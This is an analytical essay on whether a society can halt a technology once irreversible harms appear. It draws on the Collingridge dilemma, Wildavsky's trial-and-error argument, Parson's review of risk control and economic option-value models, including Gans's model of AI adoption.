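# Can a technology with irreversible harms be halted once the harms appear?

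## What a successful stop requires

Under a stop policy, a society goes ahead with a technology that promises a great deal but may do serious harm, watches what happens, and halts the technology if serious harm appears. Critics object that a technology can do irreversible harm before anyone has noticed the damage, agreed on its cause and acted.

In American technology policy, allowing experiments with new technologies by default is called permissionless innovation. In *Permissionless Innovation*, a checklist for lawmakers from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Thierer and Wilt recommend this approach unless somebody can make a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. Lawmakers would deal with any problems as they develop. But most defenders of permissionless innovation seem to want only some breathing room for innovators and less haste to regulate, according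 to *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything*, a 2017 post on the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front.

Thierer and Wilt also make an exception for targeted laws where there is potential for "clear, catastrophic, immediate, and irreversible harm". So the two sides agree that some harms call for action in advance, but they disagree about harms that are irreversible without being clear or immediate. Read literally, Thierer and Wilt's exception would not cover a disease that appears twenty years after exposure.

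### Three kinds of irreversibility

The word "irreversible" covers three different things in this argument, and a halt does something different about each.

*Irreversible harm* is damage that remains after its cause has ended, either permanently or for longer than the people affected can wait. If a pesticide wipes out a species, banning the pesticide does not bring the species back.

Adoption of a technology is *irreversible* when people cannot stop using it without unacceptable sacrifice, even when they know it is harmful. The car is the standard example. *Locked into the car* (2018), a study from the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), attributes the lock-in to mass use together with the roads, car parks and repair facilities built to support it.

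*Irreversible knowledge* is know-how that remains available after every existing product is gone. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gives the example of Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mouse pests and accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones. The work soon appeared in the open scientific literature, so the method would have remained available even if a government had destroyed every sample of the virus.

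None of the three is all-or-nothing. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in some sense because time runs one way, so the word alone is nearly useless. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as the ability to keep a system working or to restore it. He places cases on a scale from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with true irreversibility as the absolute end. A case's place on the scale depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to undo them, and whether anything can replace what was lost.

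Whether a change is reversible also depends on whom it affects, as Pols (2017) argues. If a fishery collapses and recovers in forty years, the collapse is a long interruption for the coast, but it ends the working life of a fisherman of fifty-five, who would be right to call the harm irreversible.

Human extinction is the extreme case of irreversible harm. Bostrom distinguishes terminal risks from endurable ones, which people can recover from or learn to live with. He defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The possible causes he lists include nuclear war, an engineered virus and a badly programmed superintelligence. He calls the reactive approach to these risks "unworkable" because nobody could learn from the error. This is hard to dispute for the catastrophe itself,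 but smaller accidents of the same kind might come first and serve as a warning. Bostrom accepts that smaller meteor impacts help people estimate the odds of a large one, but he thinks most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent.

### Five steps and three intervals

Short of extinction, there is something left to stop and somebody left to stop it. For the stop to work, five things have to happen in order:

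1. The harm shows itself.
2. Someone traces it to the technology.
3. Those with authority decide to stop.
4. Everyone who matters complies.
5. The damage ends when the use ends.

On a timeline, the steps look like this:

```
first serious       harm traced to       effective         damage
harm                the technology       stop              ends
  |--------------------|--------------------|-----------------|
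      detection lag         decision lag        persistence
```

The detection lag is the time from the first serious harm to its recognition as an effect of the technology. The first serious harm may come years after the first sale, and use can grow during those years without anyone having a reason to worry. The decision lag is the time from recognition to an effective order or agreement to stop. It includes the time needed to secure compliance, because an order that half the producers ignore is not effective. Persistence is the share of the damage that continues after use has stopped, and how long it lasts.

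Detection tends to be slow because harms are typically harder to notice than benefits. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, the benefits of an innovation are typically anticipated, concrete, immediate and able to be captured by particular people, while the harms are typically unanticipated, diffuse, delayed and collective. A buyer knows on the first day what the product does for her, but when a common illness rises slightly across a whole population, it isn't obvious who was harmed or when.

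Researchers who look for a harm can still trace it wrongly or fail to trace it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes the "Kehoe" problem, in which a few experts dominate a field. Kehoe was the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, and his findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

Knowing the cause of a harm does not by itself produce a decision to stop it. It was obvious that cars were killing pedestrians. Braun and Randell (2025) note that deaths and injuries on American roads met with opposition and outrage early in the twentieth century, but came to count as a public health issue only in the late 1950s and early 1960s. The World Health Organization published its report on road accidents in 1962. The detection lag for car crashes was close to zero, while the decision lag was half a century. Governments then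 began to make driving safer but did not phase out cars.

Interests also affect what people are willing to accept as known. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that when a fishery's sustainable catch is uncertain, the fleet will systematically take too much, because political pressure favours the optimistic end of the scientists' range. If they are right, the detection lag and the decision lag are not cleanly separate, because people who would lose from a stop have good reason to keep the question of cause open.

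Who must comply for a stop to succeed depends on the technology. It may be one factory, or anyone with a laboratory if the know-how is public. In the second case, a single hold-out can keep the harm going after all the others have complied.

### How damage mounts during the lag

In a hypothetical case, a household device has 10,000 users when it first causes serious harm. Each year it permanently injures one user in a thousand, and the number of users doubles. Doctors take three years to trace the injuries to the device, and the authorities take two more to halt its use.

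| Year | Users | New injuries | Total so far | State of affairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 | 10 | cause unknown |
| 2 | 20,000 | 20 | 30 | cause unknown |
| 3 | 40,000 | 40 | 70 | doctors trace the cause at year's end |
| 4 | 80,000 | 80 | 150 | cause known, no stop |
| 5 | 160,000 | 160 | 310 | stop takes effect at year's end |

By the time the stop takes effect, use is about to reach 320,000. After a total lag of five years, the technology is 32 times as widely used as when it first did serious harm. Of the 310 injuries, 240 happen after doctors have found the cause. The last year brings more injuries than the previous four combined, so shortening the lag by one year, through either an earlier diagnosis or a quicker political response, cuts injuries by more than half, to 150.

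At 320,000 users, the device would injure 320 people a year. If it also left a residue in the body that caused new injuries among former users at half that rate for three more years, another 480 people would be injured after the stop. That is more than all the injuries before the stop, and banning the device would not prevent them.

If use doubles every *d* years and the total lag is *L* years, use grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) before the stop. This factor is very sensitive to *d*. With a five-year lag, use grows by a factor of 2 if it doubles every five years and by a factor of 1,024 if it doubles every six months.

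The example leaves out some factors that would limit the harm and others that would add to it. Real markets fill up, and makers often fix the worst faults as they go, so the steep part of the curve does not last. Fast growth also produces more cases sooner, which should help doctors spot a pattern. But it brings shareholders, suppliers, employees and habits that make a stop harder to decide on. As these accumulate, a process called entrenchment, the decision lag can change. It may well be longer for the technology with 160,000 users than it would have been for the one with 10,000.

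### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher, developed a theory of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). According to Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), he began from two conditions for avoiding a technology's unwanted effects. People must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them.

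A successful stop requires enough knowledge of the harms to justify acting and a technology that can still be changed, but these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its social consequences to justify changing it. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

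Collingridge illustrated the dilemma with the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but it could not have foreseen air pollution, lead in petrol or the effect on social life. Decades later the effects were clear, but change had become very hard. He called the first situation the prediction horn of the dilemma and the second the control horn.

Collingridge argued that technologies are hard to control because they come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Genus and Stirling list the features that he thought made control harder: long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and reliance on specialised infrastructure. He used the term "control cost" for what it takes to apply a remedy once a decision has proved mistaken. Competition between firms or countries adds to the difficulty, because rivals concentrate on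 perfecting the technology they already share and stop looking for alternatives.

The prediction horn corresponds to the first two steps of a stop. There is no good ground for a halt until the harm has appeared and someone has traced it, and the detection lag measures how long that takes. The control horn corresponds to the decision and compliance, and so to the decision lag. The dilemma as Collingridge stated it in 1980 leaves out persistence. A government with perfect knowledge and complete power over a technology would escape both horns, but the damage could still continue after the last unit had left service. Collingridge recognized this elsewhere. He recommended preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and by his definition a decision is easy to correct only if the damage from a mistake can be removed quickly and cheaply.

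Collingridge called controlling a technology "difficult, and not rarely impossible", so his dilemma allows for cases where control is possible. According to *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), the dilemma rests on assumptions about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act, all of which are open to question. Croy questions the assumption about knowledge. He argues that predictability is a matter of degree and that few technologies are as new as the car was in 1908. Someone assessing the electric car in 1990 could forecast its effects far better because so much of it was already familiar.

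*Social Control of Technological Risks* holds that experience since the 1970s clearly refutes the most extreme form of the Collingridge dilemma, on which adequate control is never possible. Most of the successes it describes involve new technologies that did harm in familiar ways, such as through exhaust gases or waste, which chemists already knew how to measure. The risks of nuclear power and civil aviation were hard to calculate, but they were controlled because competent organisations ran a limited number of facilities or standardised designs, and built in several layers of protection before anything went wrong. These two cases show precaution succeeding, and so lend little support to a policy of waiting for harm.

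The pollution cases come closer to a test of going ahead first and acting later. Advocates of control often lost their first one or two attempts, but won later as the activity grew too large to ignore and engineers showed that cleaner methods were affordable. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up, for example, but controls then caught up. These controls repaired the problem without halting the activity, which is easier to achieve because the industry survives. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also counts such cases as successes only if the environment does not suffer a sudden collapse or an irreversible change before controls catch up.

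## The case for going ahead and stopping when problems appear

At its strongest, the argument for a stop policy has five premises:

1. The technology could achieve something of very great value.
2. People suffer or die while they wait for it.
3. Nobody can foresee its harms just by thinking about it.
4. Trying the technology reveals them.
5. Once the harms appear, a stop limits the loss.

If all of this is true, people die because of waiting and learn very little from it, while going ahead causes only the damage done before the technology is stopped. Writers who defend this view write mostly about the value of new technology, the harm caused by delay and the need for trials, and much less about stopping.

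### Delay has victims too

David Pearce, a British philosopher, wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in humans and other animals. In HedWeb's *Objections* he answers a critic who asks why anyone should rush into this before people are wise enough to understand what they are doing. Pearce replies that people might wait forever, because humans may become wise enough only after enhancing themselves. He also calls delay "morally reckless", since so many people and animals are suffering now. He would accept far more risk to relieve suffering than to improve lives that are already good. Most people seem to judge medicines this way, demanding more proof of safety from a better aspirin than from a drug that might save someone dying of AIDS.

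Pearce's main example is anaesthesia. William Morton demonstrated it at Massachusetts General Hospital in 1846, and within a year surgeons in Europe, Asia and Australasia were using ether and chloroform. They had no monitoring equipment and did not know how the drugs worked. Pearce grants that the profession would ideally have spent thirty years checking for delayed brain damage. But surgery without anaesthesia was close to torture, and he thinks doctors and patients were right not to wait. He admires the physician John Snow, who used the new drugs but watched his patients carefully and introduced inhalers that standardised the dose.

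This argument depends heavily on whether stopping limits the harm. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year, and regulators can approve it today or after a ten-year safety study. There is a one-in-ten chance that the drug has a fatal effect that appears only after ten years. Approval today saves 10,000 people who would otherwise die during the study. If the delayed effect would kill *D* people in all, the expected number of deaths from approval today is *D*/10, so going ahead is better as long as *D* is below 100,000. If each year of sales eventually kills 5,000 people and regulators withdraw the drug promptly after ten years, *D* is 50,000, well below that threshold. But if the drug also damages the children of its users, *D* could pass 100,000 even with a prompt withdrawal, and waiting would have been better.

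Anaesthesia would have been easy to stop because each operation was a separate trial, a death on the operating table was hard to miss, and any surgeon could stop using it. The patient who took the risk was also the one who escaped the pain. Genetic changes to embryos, which Pearce also has in mind, are different. Their effects might take decades to show, and the person who has to live with them never agreed to the trial and may pass the changes on. Pearce would answer that parents who conceive in the ordinary way also pass on genes for suffering without asking anyone.

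Pearce gives an example of how a genetic enhancement could go wrong. Mice with an extra copy of a gene for a brain receptor had better memories, but they were also chronically more sensitive to pain. Parents who had rushed to give their children the same advantage might have raised brilliant children who were in constant pain. This side effect would have been hard to predict by reasoning alone, but testing on mice was enough to reveal it. Pearce accepts that drugs and therapies for people who are already fairly content should first be rigorously tested. He would take more risks for people in desperate situations, but he does not say what result should make doctors stop.

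### Learning from error

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known defence of learning by trial. He made the case in a letter to *American Scientist*, *Trial Without Error* (1979), four days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. He argued that if people may act only when they know the outcome, they can do nothing new. The steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models are unreliable, and later ones improve because people find the faults in the early ones. With fewer trials, more faults stay hidden. Proving that no harm will occur is also very expensive, because there is always another hypothetical harm to rule out.

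Wildavsky thought precaution could make disasters worse. If every developer must guard against every conceivable harm, costs rise until only large organisations can afford to compete. A few large organisations then carry most of the risk and respond to trouble in the same way, so an unexpected failure is more likely to become a catastrophe. He preferred variety, because a country with several sources of energy can cope with the loss of one. He wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the industry. By that standard, a technology that everyone depends on is poorly suited to trial and error, even if it seemed harmless at first.

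In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky developed the letter into a general theory. It contrasts *anticipation*, which means preventing harms, with *resilience*, the capacity to cope with them afterwards. He held that the same acts and objects bring both safety and harm, so a regulator who blocks a danger usually blocks some protection too. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) reports that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can both predict a change well and know what to do about it. Neither condition concerns whether the harm could be undone. If only one condition holds, by Short's account, Wildavsky still leaned towards resilience, because preventive measures may do more harm than good.

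Resilience includes much more than stopping. In an article for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky say it draws on resources such as wealth, knowledge, energy and organisational capacity. A society with plenty of these can treat the injured, clean up rivers and build better machines. In his letter, Wildavsky expected nuclear power to lose out to competitors if it proved more dangerous at a similar cost, and he did not rely on a government to halt it. He was therefore defending something broader than a policy of stopping when problems appear.

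Wildavsky's main evidence is that rich, technologically advanced societies have become safer. According to Econlib, the American death rate fell from about 1,622 per 100,000 people a year in 1900–04 to 840 in 2003. Typhoid killed about 27 people per 100,000 at the start of that period and almost nobody by the end. Katzman (1988), in a review of *Searching for Safety*, accepts the long-run pattern but doubts that small increases in wealth always improve health, since people in Utah lived much longer than people in Nevada, which was richer.

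Short thinks Wildavsky went too far when he argued that the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers because society keeps getting safer. Many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, often through public health monitoring that an active government set up in advance. Averages for a whole society also obscure the harm to the people whose misfortunes taught everyone else. And a century of falling death rates is weak evidence of how a society would handle one enormous error, if it made no error of that size in that time.

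Short does not object to Wildavsky's advice to sample the unknown "in small doses". These do little harm and usually leave time to react. But a product whose users double every year soon stops being a small dose, even if it seems like one to each buyer.

The argument has since entered debates about AI. The economist Joshua Gans has made a formal case for faster AI adoption, based on the idea that some harms appear only in use. AEI (2024), a Washington think tank, cited *Searching for Safety* in arguing against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. AEI objected to the belief that a government committee could choose the proper safety measures.

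### Who has to prove what

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the transhumanist movement, turned this outlook into a rule, the *proactionary principle*. He proposed it in 2004 as a rival to the precautionary principle, which in its stricter versions lets regulators restrict a technology before anyone has shown that it does harm. More considers the freedom to innovate critical to humanity and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict it. He says regulators should judge risks by the available science and treat natural and technological dangers alike. They should also count the benefits that a restriction would prevent, and keep the restriction in proportion to the likely harm.

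In *Fatal to the Future* (2010), More argues that a halt reduces learning and so prolongs the uncertainty used to justify it. For example, doctors learned about some blood groups only by giving transfusions. He also fears that precaution will keep scientists from releasing genetically modified insects that might reduce deaths from Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that insects spread in Latin America. By his figures, it kills 50,000 people a year. On irreversible harm, he replies that people can reverse most environmental changes at some cost, and that permanence alone does not make a change important. Both points have some merit, but the cost of reversing a change varies widely, from replanting a hedge to rebuilding a fishery.

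More's complaint about gene therapy is a problem for a stop policy. After a patient died in a 1999 trial at the University of Pennsylvania, More thinks the Food and Drug Administration overreacted and set the field back by years, when it could have insisted on better informed consent or extra safeguards without halting all research. He may well be right. But a serious harm had appeared and the authority had responded with a halt, which is roughly what a stop policy calls for. If someone defends going ahead but also objects to this halt, a critic can fairly ask how many deaths would justify one. More's underlying worry is false alarms, though Hansen and Tickner looked for them and found few genuine ones.

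Thierer (2020), in *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation*, also puts the burden of proof on critics. Before anyone slows a technology down, he would require critics to show that the harm they fear is, for example, very likely, immediate, irreversible, or a direct danger to people's lives. An irreversible harm would be enough on its own, which makes this exception wider than the one he and Wilt recommended to lawmakers, under which a harm had to meet every condition at once.

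However, defenders of this approach still require critics to demonstrate a harm in advance, which is hard to reconcile with their argument that trials are needed because nobody can foresee it. They could reply that without some standard of proof, anyone with a frightening story could block anything. That seems right, but it supports a moderate standard, such as a plausible mechanism and some early evidence, rather than one that an unforeseen harm can never meet.

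Thierer is confident that people can reject a technology they dislike. Google launched Glass, a pair of smart glasses, in 2013 and dropped the consumer version within two years, after privacy advocates attacked it and critics started calling its users "Glassholes". Glass was easy to give up because it cost $1,500 and no city or industry depended on it.

### Popper's objection to distant goals

The philosopher Karl Popper built much of his work on the idea that people learn by finding their mistakes. This idea may support the stop policy only in part, because *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) argues that people can learn this way from piecemeal reform but not from utopian reform. The *piecemeal engineer* looks for the most urgent existing evils and tries a limited remedy, such as health insurance or a new kind of court. If the remedy fails, the damage is small and the reformer can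 adjust. The *utopian engineer* begins with a picture of the ideal society and judges each step by whether it leads there.

Popper thought the utopian engineer would find it very hard to notice a mistake. Rebuilding a society takes decades and hurts many people, so its leaders have to ignore a lot of complaints, and they will dismiss reasonable ones along with the unreasonable. The ideal may also change before anyone reaches it, and then the sacrifices were for nothing. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he added that when planners change everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result.

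A promise to stop if serious problems appear is less believable when the reason for starting is the great value of an ideal. The more the ideal is worth, the more harm its supporters can accept on the way. If the goal is to end all disease, they can accept a thousand deaths in the third year as part of the transition, and ten thousand in the sixth. They need not be dishonest or callous to do so. If they are right about the goal, the harm really is small by comparison, and they may never see a problem serious enough to justify giving up.

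Much of the case for trial and error survives this objection. Popper accepted that a piecemeal engineer could have ideals and care about the welfare of society as a whole, as long as he did not try to redesign the whole of it. Wildavsky's many independent developers fit this description well, since most of them are trying to solve a particular problem and can fail without causing the others to fail. Early anaesthesia fits it too, because it was meant to relieve a particular evil, pain during surgery, and every operation showed whether it had worked.

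Pearce's programme is a mixed case. Like Popper, who thought that suffering makes a more urgent claim on people than happiness does, Pearce would begin with suffering that exists now, and doctors could test each drug or therapy separately. But the programme aims to redesign sentient life, and someone committed to that goal could describe almost any failed therapy as an early step towards it. Thierer has no blueprint, but he writes that stasis "will be our ruin as a species". Anyone who takes that literally will find it hard to name a harm large enough to justify slowing down.

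The argument for going ahead and stopping when problems appear holds for trials judged by results people can check soon, especially if the developers say in advance what result would make them stop. It is much weaker for a project whose supporters ask for patience until the ideal arrives. A 2010 post in The New Atlantis, written against transhumanist plans, gives another reason for small steps. People can easily alter a complex system they did not design, but cannot easily predict or control it. The post describes a hypothetical 1970s project to release massive amounts of carbon dioxide because of a theory about global cooling. Its supporters could have dropped the theory within a few years, but much of the gas would have stayed in the air.

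### Which risks societies have controlled

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at UCLA, reviewed about forty years of risk management. He asked how much people knew about each risk and how much power they had to control it. He found three types of risk that societies had controlled fairly well and three that had been much harder for them to control.

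| Type of risk | Examples | Knowledge of the harm | Power to control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Controlled well* | | | |
| Familiar harm from a new technology | exhaust gases, industrial waste | good | adequate, but often late |
| Rare disaster in a complex system | nuclear power, civil aviation | limited | strong, with precaution built in |
| Extreme risk from research itself | recombinant DNA, particle colliders | very poor | very strong |
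| *Controlled with difficulty* | | | |
| Newly discovered kind of harm | smog, ozone loss, acid rain | disputed at first | weak, because the industry already exists |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | smartphones, firearms | poor | dispersed, and limited by concern for liberty |
| Loosely defined field | synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI | very poor | rules are easy to misdirect or evade |

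Parson expects many readers to doubt that nuclear power is a success, so he gives figures. He puts the public's radiation deaths from Three Mile Island and Fukushima at about zero, although the Fukushima evacuation killed roughly fifty elderly or ill people. Chernobyl killed about 35 people at the time, and he cites a projection of about 4,000 later cancer deaths. Pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 Americans in 2010 alone. These figures support Wildavsky's suspicion that people were judging reactors by an unfair standard. But engineers achieved this safety record largely through anticipation, the strategy Wildavsky trusted less.

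In the research cases, too, scientists and governments acted before anything had gone wrong. Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, assessed the danger and went on under stricter laboratory rules. While new particle colliders were still under construction, physicists examined whether they could destroy the Earth. Parson also includes experiments that made lethal influenza viruses transmissible between mammals. The United States had suspended funding for that work when he wrote, and lifted the suspension in 2017. He acknowledges that these cases prove little, because knowledge was so poor that the assessments may have been a kind of ceremony, and humanity may simply have been lucky.

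Familiar harms from new technologies are therefore the only successful type in which societies commonly went ahead first and controlled the harm later. Late control can work for these harms, but a chemist could often have predicted them from the start. A harm that nobody could have predicted usually belongs among the newly discovered harms, where control was slower and more contentious. Parson expects a new mechanism of harm to cause more difficulty and delay than a new technology. This weakens the case for the stop policy, because the stronger the argument that only trials can reveal a harm, the less reason there is to expect a quick response once they do.

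He explains that these cases drag on because scientists sincerely disagree about a new mechanism at first, and businesses with money at stake join the argument, so outsiders struggle to tell honest doubt from advocacy. Governments may also need new laws and agencies before they can act. Still, he reports that most of these problems gradually came under some control. A defender of going ahead can reasonably argue that correction counts even when it is slow.

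Slow correction is good enough only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving", as Parson puts it. If a lake recovers once a factory stops polluting it, a ten-year delay means ten bad years. But if the lake passes a threshold in the sixth year and stays dead, the later clean-up achieves little. A society that relies on stopping later therefore depends on nature being forgiving, which no policy can ensure and which people may not know in advance. Short asks whether the biosphere is fragile or remarkably robust, and whether people may already have passed tipping points from which it cannot recover.

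Parson himself recommends acting before harm appears. He expects the difficult types of risk to become more common, and mentions gene-editing kits that hobbyists could already buy for about $200. When a technology has so many users, he sees two broad choices: intervene early in research and innovation, or assume that everything will be fine. He would have regulators impose some controls before they know exactly which ones are needed, then tighten or loosen them as they learn. He admits that this would shift power from elected bodies to experts.

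### Catastrophes that allow no second trial

Trial and error also requires survivors who can learn from the error, which is why Bostrom rejects the reactive approach to existential risks. He adds that human instincts and institutions developed through long experience with dangers such as wild animals, wars and epidemics, which killed many people but left others to do better next time. Having coped with those dangers doesn't show that people could cope with one that nobody survives. He therefore wants people to look for such threats and pay for prevention before anything goes wrong.

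In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) describe a society that sees its surroundings as so precarious that the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe. People in that situation, they write, would need to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover". So even Wildavsky, the leading defender of trial and error, would have made an exception. But he also warned in his letter that the evils people can imagine are endless compared with those that have occurred, and that nobody has the resources to prevent them all.

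Some discoveries may be dangerous as soon as anyone makes them. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks whether science will one day find "recipes for ruin", cheap, simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. He thinks people are likely to find some if research continues under present institutions, and that superintelligent AI would make this happen sooner, but he does not claim to have proved it.

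He also recalls Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert who insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. That story supports Wildavsky's view that nobody can foresee everything by reasoning alone. But if a trial revealed a recipe for ruin, the recipe would stay in circulation even after the research was halted.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when a technology is powerful enough to threaten humanity and forecasts conflict, decision-makers should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. He reasoned that evolution can survive mistakes because it proceeds by small steps over a very long time, whereas modern technology takes a few enormous steps quickly. Large technical projects also gather momentum, so people are freer at the first step than at any later one. Jonas also thought that no generation had the right to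 gamble with humanity's existence, however large the possible gain.

Jonas allowed an exception for people who take an extreme risk to escape a supreme evil, but not for those who take one to win a supreme good. This resembles Pearce's distinction between relieving misery and refining happiness. Pearce could use the exception to defend a risky treatment for a desperate patient, since someone in unbearable pain already faces a supreme evil. But it would not justify a gamble on everyone else's behalf, because Jonas was asking what might justify risking all of humanity, and present suffering, however terrible, does not threaten to end humanity.

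A common reply is that a cautious rule can recommend opposite actions. A ban on research into dangerous viruses might prevent a laboratory escape, but it might also leave the world without a vaccine in the next pandemic. When both choices could lead to catastrophe, Jonas's rule of giving priority to the bad prognosis doesn't help choose between them. Econlib similarly argues that the precautionary principle assumes regulation has no health costs of its own. These objections seriously weaken Jonas's rule as a general guide, but they matter less where one option plainly carries a much larger risk of catastrophe.

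Resilience is also not obviously the better strategy when a threat is unknown. People have sometimes recommended it for unknown or catastrophic threats because nobody can calculate the odds. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (Baum, 2015) compared it with conventional risk analysis and found the two about equally suitable.

The defenders' best reply is that inaction can be irreversible too. Wildavsky quotes the economist Herbert Simon: "Inaction is also action". The death of a patient waiting for a drug in the last year of its safety study is as irreversible as a death the drug causes. Bostrom accepts that a whole civilisation can lose its future through inaction. His list of existential risks includes a world that permanently stops developing, for instance because a misguided world government has ended technological progress.

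But even though the people who die during a delay never benefit from the technology, society can still adopt it later, unless the pause has become a ban that nobody can lift. Extinction would remove that option permanently. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that for a utilitarian who counts all future lives, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He also recognised that someone who counts only the people alive today has much more reason to hurry, since all of those people would die before a long delay ended.

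## How much the power to stop is worth

A society that can halt a technology once it does harm can start using it with more doubts than if the decision were final. Economists have calculated how much more doubt is acceptable, using models of harms of limited size. The models give different answers about whether to hurry, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how people discover harm.

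### The value of keeping a choice open

The basic idea comes from two papers about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will later value it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a motorway around Paris that might destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

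Suppose a company wants to flood a valley to make a reservoir. In the first period the reservoir would be worth 2 more than the untouched valley. By the second period people will know how much the valley matters to them, and the reservoir is equally likely to be worth 12 more than the valley or 8 less.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood now | 2 | ½ × 12 − ½ × 8 = 2 | 4 |
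| Wait, then go by the average | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, then go by what people have learned | 0 | ½ × 12 = 6 | 6 |

A planner who looks only at averages floods the valley now, because 4 is more than 2. But waiting is worth 6, because the planner can then choose to flood the valley only in the good case. The difference between 6 and 2 is the *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Flooding the valley at once would be right only if the first-period gain were more than 4.

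The OECD calls this quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. If nobody will learn anything during the delay, that value is zero and the planner may as well decide now. Economists have since applied similar reasoning to companies considering whether to build a factory they could not resell, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, discusses how the two ideas are related.

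Option value can also favour waiting, because money spent on precaution may be impossible to recover. Suppose a factory can install a filter for 10, and there is an even chance that its smoke is harmful. Harmful smoke would do damage of 4 in the first period and 20 in the second. Installing the filter now costs 10 and prevents 12 of damage on average, a net gain of 2. If the owners wait, they will know in the second period whether the smoke is harmful, and will buy the filter only if it is. The average net gain is then ½ × (20 − 10) = 5, so waiting is better, even though it may mean a period of harmful smoke.

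The result changes if the damage lasts. If harmful smoke from the first period also left a residue that did another 10 of damage later, installing the filter now would be worth 7, while waiting would still be worth 5. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) describes how economists weigh these two irreversibilities, the sunk cost of a regulation and the lasting benefit of avoided damage.

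Climate policy involves both irreversible damage and sunk costs. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if learning is slow and tipping points come quickly. With realistic climate figures, the irreversible damage typically outweighs the sunk costs, which supports introducing a carbon tax soon.

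The general result has exceptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that irreversibility favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised, but may not when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, finds that some conclusions change when planners can choose any scale of development instead of all or nothing.

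### Going ahead with the power to quit

Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed what a society gains by waiting before it commits. Under a stop policy, a society instead starts at once and relies on being able to quit. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that starting at once can be the better way to learn, and that regulators who learn about harms from real use should generally want AI to spread faster.

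The manuscript version of Gans (2024) uses a two-period model. At full use, a technology brings a benefit *b* in each period. With probability μ, it is harmful and also does damage *d* in each period. The second period is weighted by a discount factor δ, slightly less than 1. In the examples below, *b* is 1, *d* is 4 and δ is 0.9.

If there is no power to stop and nothing to learn, each period is worth *b* − μ*d* on average, so adoption is worthwhile only if μ is below *b*/*d*, which is 0.25.

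Now suppose that people can give the technology up, and that full use in the first period always reveals whether it is harmful. The first period is still worth *b* − μ*d*. In the second period, society keeps the technology if it is harmless and drops it if it is harmful, so that period is worth (1 − μ)*b* on average. The total is:

```
b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b
```

This is positive if μ is below (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*), which is 1.9/4.9, or 0.39. So the power to stop raises the acceptable probability of harm from 0.25 to 0.39. (The manuscript prints *d* − δ*b* in the denominator, which would give 0.61, but its own derivation leads to *d* + δ*b*.)

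When μ is between 0.25 and 0.39, society expects a loss in the first period but uses the technology anyway to learn whether it is harmful. At μ = 0.3, the expected loss in the first period is 0.2. The expected gain in the second is 0.63, because there is a 70% chance that the technology is harmless and society can keep using it with confidence. The expected total is a gain of 0.43. This is the strongest case for the stop policy, and it supports trying things that will probably turn out well.

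The calculation is different if adoption is irreversible. In that case, Gans assumes that use in the second period can't fall below use in the first. The chance of discovering a harm equals the scale of first-period use, so use at half scale has a 50% chance of revealing a real harm. Wider use makes discovery more likely but commits society to more damage if a harm is found.

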